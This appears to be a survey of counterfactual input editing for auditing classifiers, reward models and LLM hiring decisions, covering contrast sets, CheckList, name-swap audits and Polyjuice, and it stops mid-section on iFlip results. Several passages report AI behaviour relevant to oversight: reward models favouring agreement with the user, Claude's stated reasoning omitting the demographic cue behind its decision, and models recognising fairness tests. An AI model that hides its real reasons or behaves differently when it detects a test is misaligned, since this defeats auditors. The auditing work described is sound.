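# Hand-made and generated counterfactual inputs for finding what a classifier relies on

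## What an edited input reveals about a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, a sentiment classifier marks a review as positive or negative, and an image classifier may output whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A language model that answers yes or no to a question about a text is also a classifier in this broad sense. Most classifiers today are neural networks. To train one, developers collect examples with the correct answer for each (its label) and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels. The resulting network contains millions or billions of numbers, and inspecting them does not usually show which features of an input affect the output.

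Developers normally check such a rule by measuring held-out accuracy, which means keeping some labelled examples out of training and counting how many the classifier gets right. They usually split one pool of data at random, so any regularity throughout the pool appears in both parts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with images of stars and moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two categories, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or position. No test on images with the same layout can distinguish these rules. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places.

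Position in that dataset is a spurious feature because it correlates with the right answer without determining it. Real datasets also contain spurious features. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the image. It did reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, but its performance on scans from new hospitals was surprisingly low. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, mentions models of sheet-metal manufacturing that predicted product quality from production speed, although quality depended on the forces on the metal.

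In natural language inference, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that in one well-known dataset of such pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples, in either the training set or the test set. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by treating "cat" as evidence against entailment, and the held-out test won't reveal this shortcut. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that two image models reached strong accuracy on the same task while relying on quite distinct spurious patterns.

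### What natural inputs leave open

A correlation between a feature and a label in the training data is a reason to suspect that a classifier relies on the feature, but it doesn't show that it does. In MNLI, a large inference dataset, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it does not. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models trained on MNLI use features like this. They picked ten features with a solid statistical link to one of the labels, edited each feature out of real examples, and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT, a language model from 2018, depended on nine of the ten, and its close relative RoBERTa depended on six. Neither model used the feature that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though its odds ratio was about 10.

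A more direct method is to compare the model's outputs on natural inputs that contain the feature with its outputs on natural inputs that lack it. But inputs that contain the feature tend to differ from the rest in other ways too. Scans that show a metal token, for example, come from a particular hospital with its own machines, patients and reasons for ordering an X-ray, and any of these could produce a difference between the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this kind of comparison on examples whose correct label differs from the one the feature suggests, but they used it only to decide which features were worth editing.

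An edit separates a feature from the others that usually appear with it. For example, a researcher can copy a scan, erase only the token, and run the classifier on both versions. The patient and the machine are the same in each, so if the output changes, removing the token caused it.

The altered scan is a counterfactual input, a copy of an input edited to see how the model's output changes. A feature is a dependency of the model if changing only that feature changes the output. Changing only one feature is hard. If an editor erases the token and also blurs the shoulder beside it, the blur may have caused any change in the output.

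Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalize the idea in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be information that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, with probability one. In their simplest example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment.

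The formula does not specify what belongs in Z. Veitch and colleagues also describe a model that predicts star ratings from film reviews. Its output changes when "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, is replaced with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor. They leave it to the analyst to decide, for each application, whether genre is a fair clue to the rating.

### Four outcomes of an edit

An edit is label-changing if it changes the correct answer and label-preserving if it doesn't. The model's output may change or stay the same after either kind of edit, which gives four combinations.

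| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label changes | The model responded to a relevant change, though perhaps for a bad reason | The model missed a relevant change |
| Correct label stays the same | The model depends on something irrelevant | No sign, on this input, that the model depends on the edited feature |

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) describes a sentiment classifier that correctly labels "It is great for kids" positive. Changing "kids" to "no one" turns the sentence into a complaint, but the classifier still labels it positive. A standard method for scoring the importance of words had marked "kids" as important to the prediction, so the scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

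A classifier making the opposite error might label the restaurant review "We went on Tuesday and the soup was cold" negative, but label it positive when "Tuesday" is changed to "Sunday", even though the soup is still cold. Perhaps most of the Sunday reviews in the training data came from people enjoying a long brunch, so the classifier learned to use the day of the week as a cue.

In both examples at least one of the two outputs must be wrong, and an auditor can tell this without a labelled dataset, just by knowing how the edit should affect the correct answer. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) built a testing method on this idea in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their invariance tests make edits that preserve the label and check that the output stays the same, while their directional tests make edits that should move the output in a known direction. Replacing place names in tweets to airlines with other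 place names changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases and Microsoft's in 7.0%. Adding a hostile sentence such as "You are lame" made Google's output noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases and Microsoft's in 0.8%. These rates are for the services as they were in November 2019, so they don't describe current models. They do show that the gap between two models can depend on which edits the auditor tries, since Microsoft's service did better by about 14 percentage points with the place names and about 34 with the hostile sentences.

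A classifier that output "positive" for every input would pass any audit that used only label-preserving edits. The problem also affects less extreme classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardening models against small, meaningless changes to the input made them worse at detecting small changes that did alter the correct class.

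The two combinations in which the model behaves well are only limited evidence that its rule is right. A crude classifier that treats any sentence containing "no" as negative would handle "It is great for no one" correctly but fail on "There is no better place for kids". If the output stays the same under a label-preserving edit, that shows only that the model doesn't depend on the edited feature for that input. Gardner and colleagues say that their contrast sets (small groups of near-identical inputs with different correct answers) have only negative predictive power, because failure shows that the model's rule is wrong nearby but success does not show that it is right. This is true of edited inputs in general, since nobody can try every edit.

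People sometimes disagree about which row of the table an edit belongs in. Wu and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether two questions are duplicates. It predicted with 98.2% confidence that a question about helping a friend with serious depression matched another about helping a friend "who is in depression". Changing "friend" to "woman" in the second question flipped the prediction. Wu and colleagues present this as surprising because "friend" had a low importance score. But a reader could fairly say that the two questions no longer ask the same thing, in which case the new prediction was correct.

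### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The literature uses "counterfactual" in two senses. In work on explaining models, it means an edit that flips the model's prediction. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the text c that minimises dist(x, c) subject to f(c) = y′. Here x is the original input, which the model f puts in class y, y′ is some other class, and dist measures how much the text has changed. The definition does not include the correct label.

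In work on building training data, a counterfactual is an edit that flips the correct label, whatever any model outputs. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction in a footnote, but it deserves more prominence because the meaning of "valid" depends on it. An edit is valid in the explanation sense if the model's output reaches the desired class, and valid in the training-data sense if the correct label has changed. A high rate of validity in one sense implies nothing about the rate in the other. "It is great for no one" is a counterfactual in the training-data sense but a failure in the explanation sense, because the classifier still output "positive".

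For an audit, the interesting cases are often those where the two senses differ. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two edits to a face, each of which flips a classifier's prediction of whether the person is smiling. One edit reshapes the mouth so that the person smiles, while the other makes a watermark more opaque and leaves the mouth unchanged. Only the watermark edit points to a spurious feature, and someone has to look at the pictures to tell which edit that is. If an edited picture no longer resembles realistic data, the flip may reflect only the network's erratic behaviour on strange inputs, in which case it gives no information about the features the model uses on ordinary ones.

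*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) calls for edits that change both the model's prediction and the correct label, but notes that its algorithm cannot enforce the second change because it has no access to the correct label. This limitation can be useful. Suppose a model predicts that a code change will slow a program down, and the edit that reverses the prediction only touches a call to the user interface, which has nothing to do with speed. A programmer who sees that edit has good reason to distrust the prediction.

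### From one edit to an average effect

One flipped output proves that a dependency exists for at least one input, but to measure how large it is and how widely it holds, an auditor needs many edits and a number to average. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the probability it assigns to a label. Ravuru and Srivastava measured how far the probability of the suspect label fell when they removed a feature, and did not count average shifts smaller than 3 percentage points as a dependency. For a language model whose answers vary from one run to the next, the auditor can count answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) samples ten answers to a question with a cue in the prompt, such as a professor's stated opinion, and ten with the cue removed, then compares how often the answers agree with the cue.

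Reward models can be tested in the same way, and they are among the most consequential things to audit. A reward model scores the quality of an answer to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a language model. This training pushes the language model towards whatever raises the score, including spurious features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists several that researchers have reported: length, agreement with the user's beliefs, overconfidence, the position of an answer in a pair, and the style of particular models. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which starts from 50 pairs of answers and filters candidate explanations with counterfactual tests, adds redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Because a score has no correct category, a label-preserving edit for a reward model is one that leaves the answer's quality unchanged. Quality is harder to judge than whether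 a review is positive, since readers may disagree about whether an extra paragraph is helpful or padding.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the quantity to measure. Let W be an attribute that an answer either has (W = 1) or lacks (W = 0), and let R be the score. For each answer, imagine two versions, Y(1) with the attribute and Y(0) without it, identical in every other respect. The average effect of W is

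E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))].

The dataset contains only one of the two versions of any answer. The obvious substitute, which they call the naive method, compares the answers that happen to have the attribute with those that happen to lack it:

E[R(Y) | W = 1] − E[R(Y) | W = 0].

An invented example shows how the naive method and counterfactual edits can give different results. A reward model gives an answer 5 points if its spelling is clean and 3 if it has typos, regardless of tone. The dataset has ten cheerful answers, two of them with typos, and ten gloomy answers, eight of them with typos. The cheerful answers average 4.6 and the gloomy ones 3.4, so the naive method attributes a 1.2-point effect to cheerfulness. Switching each answer's tone while leaving its typos in place changes no scores, so the average effect is zero. The naive method can also miss a real effect. If the model gave gloomy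 answers a bonus of 1.2 points, both groups would average 4.6 and the naive method would show no effect, although making a gloomy answer cheerful would lower its score by 1.2 points every time.

More data does not help, because typos and gloom would still occur together in a million answers. Reber and colleagues deliberately created this problem by adding typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel. A review's first letter should not affect its reward, yet the naive estimate made an initial vowel seem to lower it, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos. On leading reward models, the naive method also gave much larger effects for length than their own estimator, which rewrites each answer twice so that the rewriter's side effects tend to cancel. They suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That is a strong conclusion to draw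 from one method of estimation, but the results do mean that a raw correlation between length and reward is poor evidence that a model relies on length.

If changing an attribute raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point, the average effect is zero even though every score changed. The individual pairs are therefore worth examining as well as the mean.

### The three jobs of an audit

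All of this assumes that a suitable edited copy is available. Getting one involves three tasks, and an audit can go wrong at each.

Before making an edit, the auditor has to choose a feature to change, known as the target attribute. A dependency that nobody thinks to test stays hidden, however good the edits are. An edit is hand-made if a person writes it or designs a rule or template that produces it, and generated if a generative model writes it, even if a person chose the feature. The two kinds of edit differ a good deal in cost and in the range of changes they tend to produce.

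The remaining job is to check that the edit is valid. For an audit, this means that the correct label changed or stayed the same as the auditor assumed, nothing else changed along with the target attribute, and the result is realistic. Ravuru and Srivastava automated all three jobs. One language model proposed the features, another wrote the edits, and a short program confirmed that the feature was gone while a third model judged whether the correct label was unchanged. In a direct audit of 100 edits that had passed, the label was unchanged in 94. They acknowledge, however, that an edit that removes the target pattern cannot hold every other property of the text fixed.

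## Counterfactual inputs written by people

People edited inputs by hand long before language models could, and they still do. Some spend several minutes rewriting a whole review, while others replace one name and reuse the swap thousands of times.

### Crowd rewriting

*Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) introduced the practice of paying crowd workers to write label-changing edits. The researchers wanted training data in which spurious features no longer correlate with the label, but the same edits can also be used to test a classifier. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, admitting only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. Of the 713 people who took part, 518 wrote edits that appear in the final data.

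One set of edits started from 2,500 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Each review went to two workers, who were told to rewrite it so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. The last instruction matters most for an audit. If a worker turns a complaint about a horror film into praise but leaves it a horror film, a classifier that treats "horror" as a negative sign will tend to misclassify the new version.

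Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. For 60 reviews, neither revision was good enough. For each of the other 2,440, they kept one revision, chosen at random.

Workers also edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, changing only one sentence in each pair. For this task, three workers from a separate group judged whether the new label fitted each pair. The researchers followed unanimous verdicts, settled the rest themselves, and discarded about 9% of the data. In pilot runs, workers took roughly five minutes to revise a review and four to revise an inference sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, and the whole study cost $10,778.14.

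Kaushik and colleagues found eight common patterns in the review edits. Workers replaced modifiers, added new ones, inserted phrases, weakened praise with qualifiers, and changed star ratings. They also recast facts as hopes (a world that "is fantastic" became one that "is supposed to be fantastic"), put scare quotes around praise to suggest sarcasm, and shifted the perspective ("not all of the story makes full sense" became "some of the story makes sense").

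Two workers given the same review seldom changed the same words. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of word positions both workers edited by the number at least one of them edited. This averaged 25.5% overall, 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 16.2% for reviews of more than 300. So a review has no single minimal edit, and a classifier that labels one worker's version correctly may mislabel the other's.

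Classifiers of the time were less accurate on the revisions. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that here used word counts, was trained on 1,707 original reviews. It scored 80.0% on original reviews but 51.0% on the revisions, which is about chance. BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 82.2%. But on inference, BERT dropped from 90.4% to 54.3% when workers had edited the first sentence, even after training on 500,000 pairs. A network that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 69.0% on the originals and 15.4% on these edited pairs, far below the one in three expected from guessing. The edits changed the correct label but left the second sentence the same, so any clue in that sentence still pointed to the old label.

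Some of the drop may come from the way the workers wrote their revisions. BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so the revisions had a recognisable style. When the support vector machine was trained on revisions instead, it scored 91.2% on revisions but 58.3% on originals, which also suggests that the edits had regularities of their own.

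Crowd edits have a weaker record as training data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared RoBERTa trained on 8,300 inference pairs, most of them Kaushik's edits, with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Training on the edits gave no advantage on pairs from other sources. It led to worse results when the researchers appended "and false is not true" to test examples, which adds a negation without changing the label. Huang and colleagues still recommend this kind of editing for test sets.

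### Contrast sets by experts

In Gardner and colleagues' method, experts do the editing, preferably the people who built the dataset. The experts first list the phenomena that the dataset is supposed to test. They then sample items from the test set and make small changes, each of which targets one of those phenomena and usually changes the label. They do not look at a model's outputs while editing, because that would bias the edits towards that model's weaknesses.

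For a dataset about grammatical structure, an editor changed "They demanded talks with local US commanders" to "They demanded talks with great urgency", so that "with" belongs to "demanded" instead of "talks". For a dataset in which a model classifies a sentence as true or false of two photographs, editors changed "two dogs" to "three dogs" or "cats", or replaced one of the photographs.

Models are scored on such sets by contrast consistency. Let C(x) be the contrast set around an original x, containing versions x′ with correct labels y′. A model f is consistent on C(x) if f(x′) = y′ for every member, and its contrast consistency is the share of sets on which it is consistent. The published figures count the original as a member. A parser that always attached "with" to the verb would get one of the two sentences above right, so its accuracy would be 50% and its consistency would be zero.

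Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model that was strong at the time on each. The table shows six of the datasets. Scores are percentages, and some of the times are total hours divided by the number of edits.

| Task | Originals | Edited items | Contrast consistency | Minutes per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 7 |
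| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 3 |
| Whether a sentence is true of two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 | 0.5 (text), 2 (image) |
| Which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 | 4 |
| Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1 |
| What a prepositional phrase attaches to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 10–15 |

Across all ten datasets, scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. Most edits took one to three minutes each, or about 17 to 50 hours per thousand edits.

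Consistency is lower than accuracy partly because it requires the model to be right on both versions. A model that is right 80% of the time on each version, with unrelated errors, gets both right 64% of the time. For the film reviews, multiplying the two accuracies gives 79%, close to the measured consistency of 77.8%, so the consistency score adds little there. For prepositional phrases, the product is 30% but the measured consistency is 17.3%. The parser was often right on one version and wrong on the other, which Gardner and colleagues attribute to a fixed preference for attaching the preposition to a particular word, whatever comes after it.

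Models might score lower on edited items because those items are harder. To test this, the researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 originals and their edited versions in each of four datasets. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. Their largest drop was 6.8 points, on a reading task where the model's score dropped by 15.1 points, so difficulty explains at most part of the model's drop.

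Experts and crowd workers also edited the same film reviews, which allows a rough comparison between the two groups. The accuracy of BERT, trained on 19,000 reviews, fell from 93.2% to 88.3% on the crowd workers' versions. A similar BERT model fell from 93.8% to 84.2% on the experts' versions, a drop about twice as large. This is only one kind of model on one dataset, but it fits Gardner and colleagues' view that a dataset's authors know best what it should test.

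### The case for a human editor

The best argument for writing edits by hand is that a person who understands the task can choose the new label and write the text to fit it. Changing a text's label requires knowing where the boundary between the labels lies, and Gardner and colleagues point out that an automatic method usually needs a model that can already perform the task. If that model has the same weakness as the classifier under audit, it may produce an edit with the wrong label, and the classifier's mistake will then score as correct.

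People can also make changes that depend on the rest of the text. In one contrast set, the original review praises a collection of eleven short films but calls one of them the weakest part. The expert turned the praise into a complaint and, further down, changed "It is really the weakest part" to "It is not the weakest part", so that the remark about that film fit the new verdict. Each edit to a prepositional phrase took ten minutes or more, because the editor had to find a noun phrase that sounded natural and forced the other reading, then redo part of the grammatical annotation.

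This argument was stronger in 2020, when few programs could rewrite a paragraph sensibly. Language models can now do this, so a person's main advantage is deciding what the right answer is.

### Templates and CheckList

Ribeiro and colleagues gave up some of this sensitivity to context to get more test cases. Their method, CheckList, starts from a matrix. The rows are capabilities a language classifier should have, such as handling negation, synonyms, names or the order of events. The columns are invariance tests, directional tests and minimum functionality tests. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels that targets one behaviour.

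A person writes a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and a list of words for each slot, and a program generates a sentence from every combination. RoBERTa can suggest words for a slot, and the person sorts them. The sentences are simple, but they reveal failures that ordinary test data do not reveal. BERT was 91.5% accurate on sentences containing negation in a standard sentiment dataset, but it failed 84.8% of simple cases like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

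When only one slot in a template varies, the sentences are counterfactual versions of one another. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model contexts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the woman was not the doctor, it wrongly picked her only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the pattern reversed, and the model wrongly picked the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

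Two studies measured what people find with CheckList in a given amount of time. In the first, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service used it for about five hours. They thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20, and found many bugs they had not known about, although they already tested the service extensively.

The second was a controlled experiment. Three groups of six practitioners had two hours to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Those without guidance wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. A group with only the list of capabilities wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. A group that also had the templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs. Templates raised the number of examples per test from 5 to 198, but most of the gain in bugs came with the list. The numbers are rough because the groups were small,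 and the participants rated the bugs themselves, although a new rater later gave nearly identical totals. The results suggest that not knowing what to test limits people testing a model by hand more than the labour of writing examples does.

### Swapping names and other demographic cues

The easiest hand-made edit is replacing a name. Economists developed the method to study employers, sending them matched fictitious résumés under different names. In an experiment published in 2004, résumés with names common among White Americans received 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. For a classifier that screens résumés, swapping the name preserves the correct label because a name does not affect a person's qualifications.

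Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the method to language models that answer yes or no when asked whether to interview a candidate. They took real résumés from information technology, changed the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White, male or female candidate, and compared interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In the simple condition, the prompt contained little besides the résumé. In the realistic condition, it also named the company and its locations and quoted the culture description from the company's careers page. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, with Meta as the company.

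| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The gaps between women and men were generally smaller and favoured women. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but when they deleted it, gaps of similar size remained in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Changing the wording of the instruction also changed Mistral's race gap, which was 4.1 points under one instruction and 14.9 under another. The race gap mostly disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, but came back when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

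The difference between the two conditions may come partly from the models' acceptance rates. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates under the simple prompt, which leaves few close decisions that a name could change, and 40% under the realistic prompt. Among the four open-weight models, the two whose acceptance rates fell the most also had the largest gaps. Either way, an auditor who had used only the simple prompt would have passed all seven models.

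Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the demographic signal, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning. In one case, Claude accepted a résumé under the name "Tamika Williams", citing transferable skills from a government career, but rejected the same résumé under the name "Todd Baker", partly because the candidate had worked mainly in government.

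Later audits have found smaller effects. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 pairs of profiles through each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by at most 3.01 points. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. It gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but most of those differences cancelled out in the average. The direction of the effect also depends on the attribute. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models as a group favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

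Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and the gap in yes/no hiring decisions was 0.2 points. But they used minimal prompts, with which Karvonen and Marks had also found little difference between groups. Their result therefore does not show that current models would stay neutral if the prompt included a company's culture page.

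Their study is more useful for what it shows about checking an audit. When four applications shown side by side differed only in the name, or only in a hobby, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also built disguised comparisons, in which the applications differed in quality and each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level. Being listed first in these comparisons helped a candidate about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference they measured.

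They also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether the analysis would recover them. It recovered a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. In one side experiment, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but another check showed that the design had mistakenly given the two groups different applications. On applications shared by both groups, the difference was 0.01.

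Names have to be checked too, because they signal more than race. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, warn that a name may also suggest education, income or citizenship, and recommend names that researchers have already tested on people. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, tested whether language models also associate names with social status. One model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower in status and another rated none that way, while no model rated any White-coded name as lower. A difference in results between Black-coded and White-coded names may therefore partly reflect perceived class, and separating this from the effect of race would take an experiment that holds perceived status fixed.

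Other cues have the same difficulty. Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line about an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at Georgetown or Emory. Mistral favoured the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The colleges differ in prestige as well as in who attends them, so the researchers computed the direction in the model's internal activity that separated Black from White names in another dataset, and neutralised it. Mistral then favoured Georgetown and Emory by about one point, which is good evidence that the college line had worked largely through race. An auditor without access to the model's internals cannot run that check but can try several cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that cues for the same group produce different average outcomes,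 so a model that shows no bias when tested with names may still show bias when tested with a college, a dialect or an explicit statement of race.

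## Text edits written by language models

A simple program can swap names, but turning a complaint into praise, or a confident answer into a hesitant one, requires rewriting the text in context. Language models can now do this in place of paid editors. Some generators don't use the classifier being audited, while others use its outputs to determine what to change.

### Polyjuice

Earlier programs could each make only one or two types of change, such as paraphrasing or replacing single words. Polyjuice, released by Wu and colleagues in 2021, was the first general-purpose generator. It is GPT-2, a language model from 2019, trained further on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. The pairs came from six existing datasets, including the hand-made edits of Kaushik and Gardner, and from near-identical sentences that happened to occur in other collections.

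Each training example contains the original sentence, a control code that names the type of change, a copy of the edited sentence with blanks where the words differ, and the words that fill the blanks. The table shows what each of the eight codes does to "A dog is embraced by the woman".

| Control code | Type of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| negation | Adds or removes a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman |
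| quantifier | Changes a quantity | Three dogs are embraced by the woman |
| lexical | Changes one word or noun phrase | A dog is attacked by the woman |
| resemantic | Replaces a short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket |
| insert | Adds a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman |
| delete | Removes a short phrase | A dog is embraced |
| restructure | Changes the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman |
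| shuffle | Swaps phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog |

A user can give Polyjuice only a sentence, or can also specify the code and the position of the blanks, which Polyjuice otherwise chooses. Given "It is great for kids", the negation code, and blanks before "great" and after "for", Polyjuice can fill in "not" and "children". Models without codes filled the gap in "It is … great for kids" with "also" or "fun and", which don't negate the sentence.

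Some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense, so Wu and colleagues added a fluency filter. Ordinary GPT-2 scores the original and edited sentences, and the filter discards the edit if its log-probability is more than 10 points below the original's. This limit is lenient, because with natural logarithms an edit can be about 22,000 times less probable than the original and still pass. A stricter limit would also remove fluent but surprising edits. Depending on the task, crowd workers judged 76% to 86% of the edits likely to have been written by a native speaker.

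Polyjuice has no information about the classification task, so its output doesn't indicate whether an edit changes the correct label. To build contrast sets, Wu and colleagues showed crowd workers an original text and its label, along with three edits, and asked them to label each edit or reject it as not fluent. They then dropped the edits that kept the original label, which were 40% to 63% of the total, depending on the task. The table gives the results, in percentages, for the best available classifier on each task.

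| Task | Originals | Edited items | Drop | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8 | 84.9 | 8.9 | 76.1 |
| Natural language inference | 91.6 | 72.3 | 19.3 | 56.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5 | 75.3 | 12.2 | 61.1 |

On Gardner's expert-made sets, classifiers scored 9.8 points lower on average and had a consistency of about 64%. Wu and colleagues conclude that Polyjuice can produce such sets without experts. The size of the drop supports this but doesn't show that the two kinds of set expose the same errors, because the tasks and classifiers mostly differed and a classifier could lose ten points on each set for unrelated reasons.

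The method saves labour because labelling an edit is quicker than writing one. The workers took a median of 10 seconds per edit. After careless workers and unfluent edits were removed, labelling took about 36 seconds per usable inference item. Wu and colleagues compare this with about two minutes for each of Kaushik's hand-written inference edits, before any quality checks, although Kaushik's pilot runs took longer. Wu and colleagues paid $2.50 for about 15 minutes, so 36 seconds of labelling cost around 10 cents, whereas Kaushik paid 65 cents per revision. The saving is smaller for a contrast set, which needs edits that change the label. If about half of the edits do, each one that does takes a little over a minute of labelling.

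Polyjuice can also help an auditor follow up a suspicion. Contradictions in inference datasets tend to contain negation, so Wu and colleagues applied Polyjuice's negation code to 895 pairs that a RoBERTa model had correctly labeled neutral. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to contradiction in about 43% of cases. Replacing "the" or "a" with "no", which a person testing negation by hand might well not have tried, changed it in 92.8%. Some of the new predictions may be correct, but many are not. For example, if a woman is holding a baby by a window, "No woman is looking out the window" may be true or false, but the model labeled it a contradiction.

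Polyjuice still needs guidance on what to change. When Wu and colleagues used its edits to train models for natural language inference and duplicate-question detection, random edits helped no more than the same number of ordinary examples. They got better results when they chose which patterns to blank out, such as prepositions. For example, "His surfboard is beneath him" became "His surfboard is next to him".

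### Searching for an edit that flips the prediction

Polyjuice never runs the classifier under audit, so an auditor can reuse its edits on any number of models and compare their error rates, but will learn nothing about a particular model from many of them. A guided search instead uses the model's behaviour to find edits that change its prediction. In the usual version, a scoring method ranks the words by their influence on the prediction, the program masks the most influential ones, and a language model fills the gaps with words that fit a different label. The program then runs the classifier on the new text and, if the prediction has not flipped, masks more words or tries other replacements. MiCE, a 2021 system for debugging text classifiers, works in roughly this way.

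Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, replace the masking with repeated prompting. Their system, iFlip, prompts a language model to edit a text so that the classifier will output a chosen label, then runs the classifier on the result. iFlip stops if the classifier outputs that label. Otherwise, it returns the edit to the language model with feedback and prompts it to try again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, a critique written by the language model, or a combination of these.

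The main tests used BERT as the classifier. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3.3 70B's edits that flipped BERT's prediction. "Single prompt" means one request for a minimal edit, with no feedback.

| Task | Single prompt | iFlip, written critique | iFlip, combined feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 92.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Topic of news articles | 41.6 | 90.0 | 97.5 |
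| Inference, first sentence edited | 40.2 | 56.6 | 59.2 |
| Inference, second sentence edited | 53.4 | 68.0 | 60.2 |

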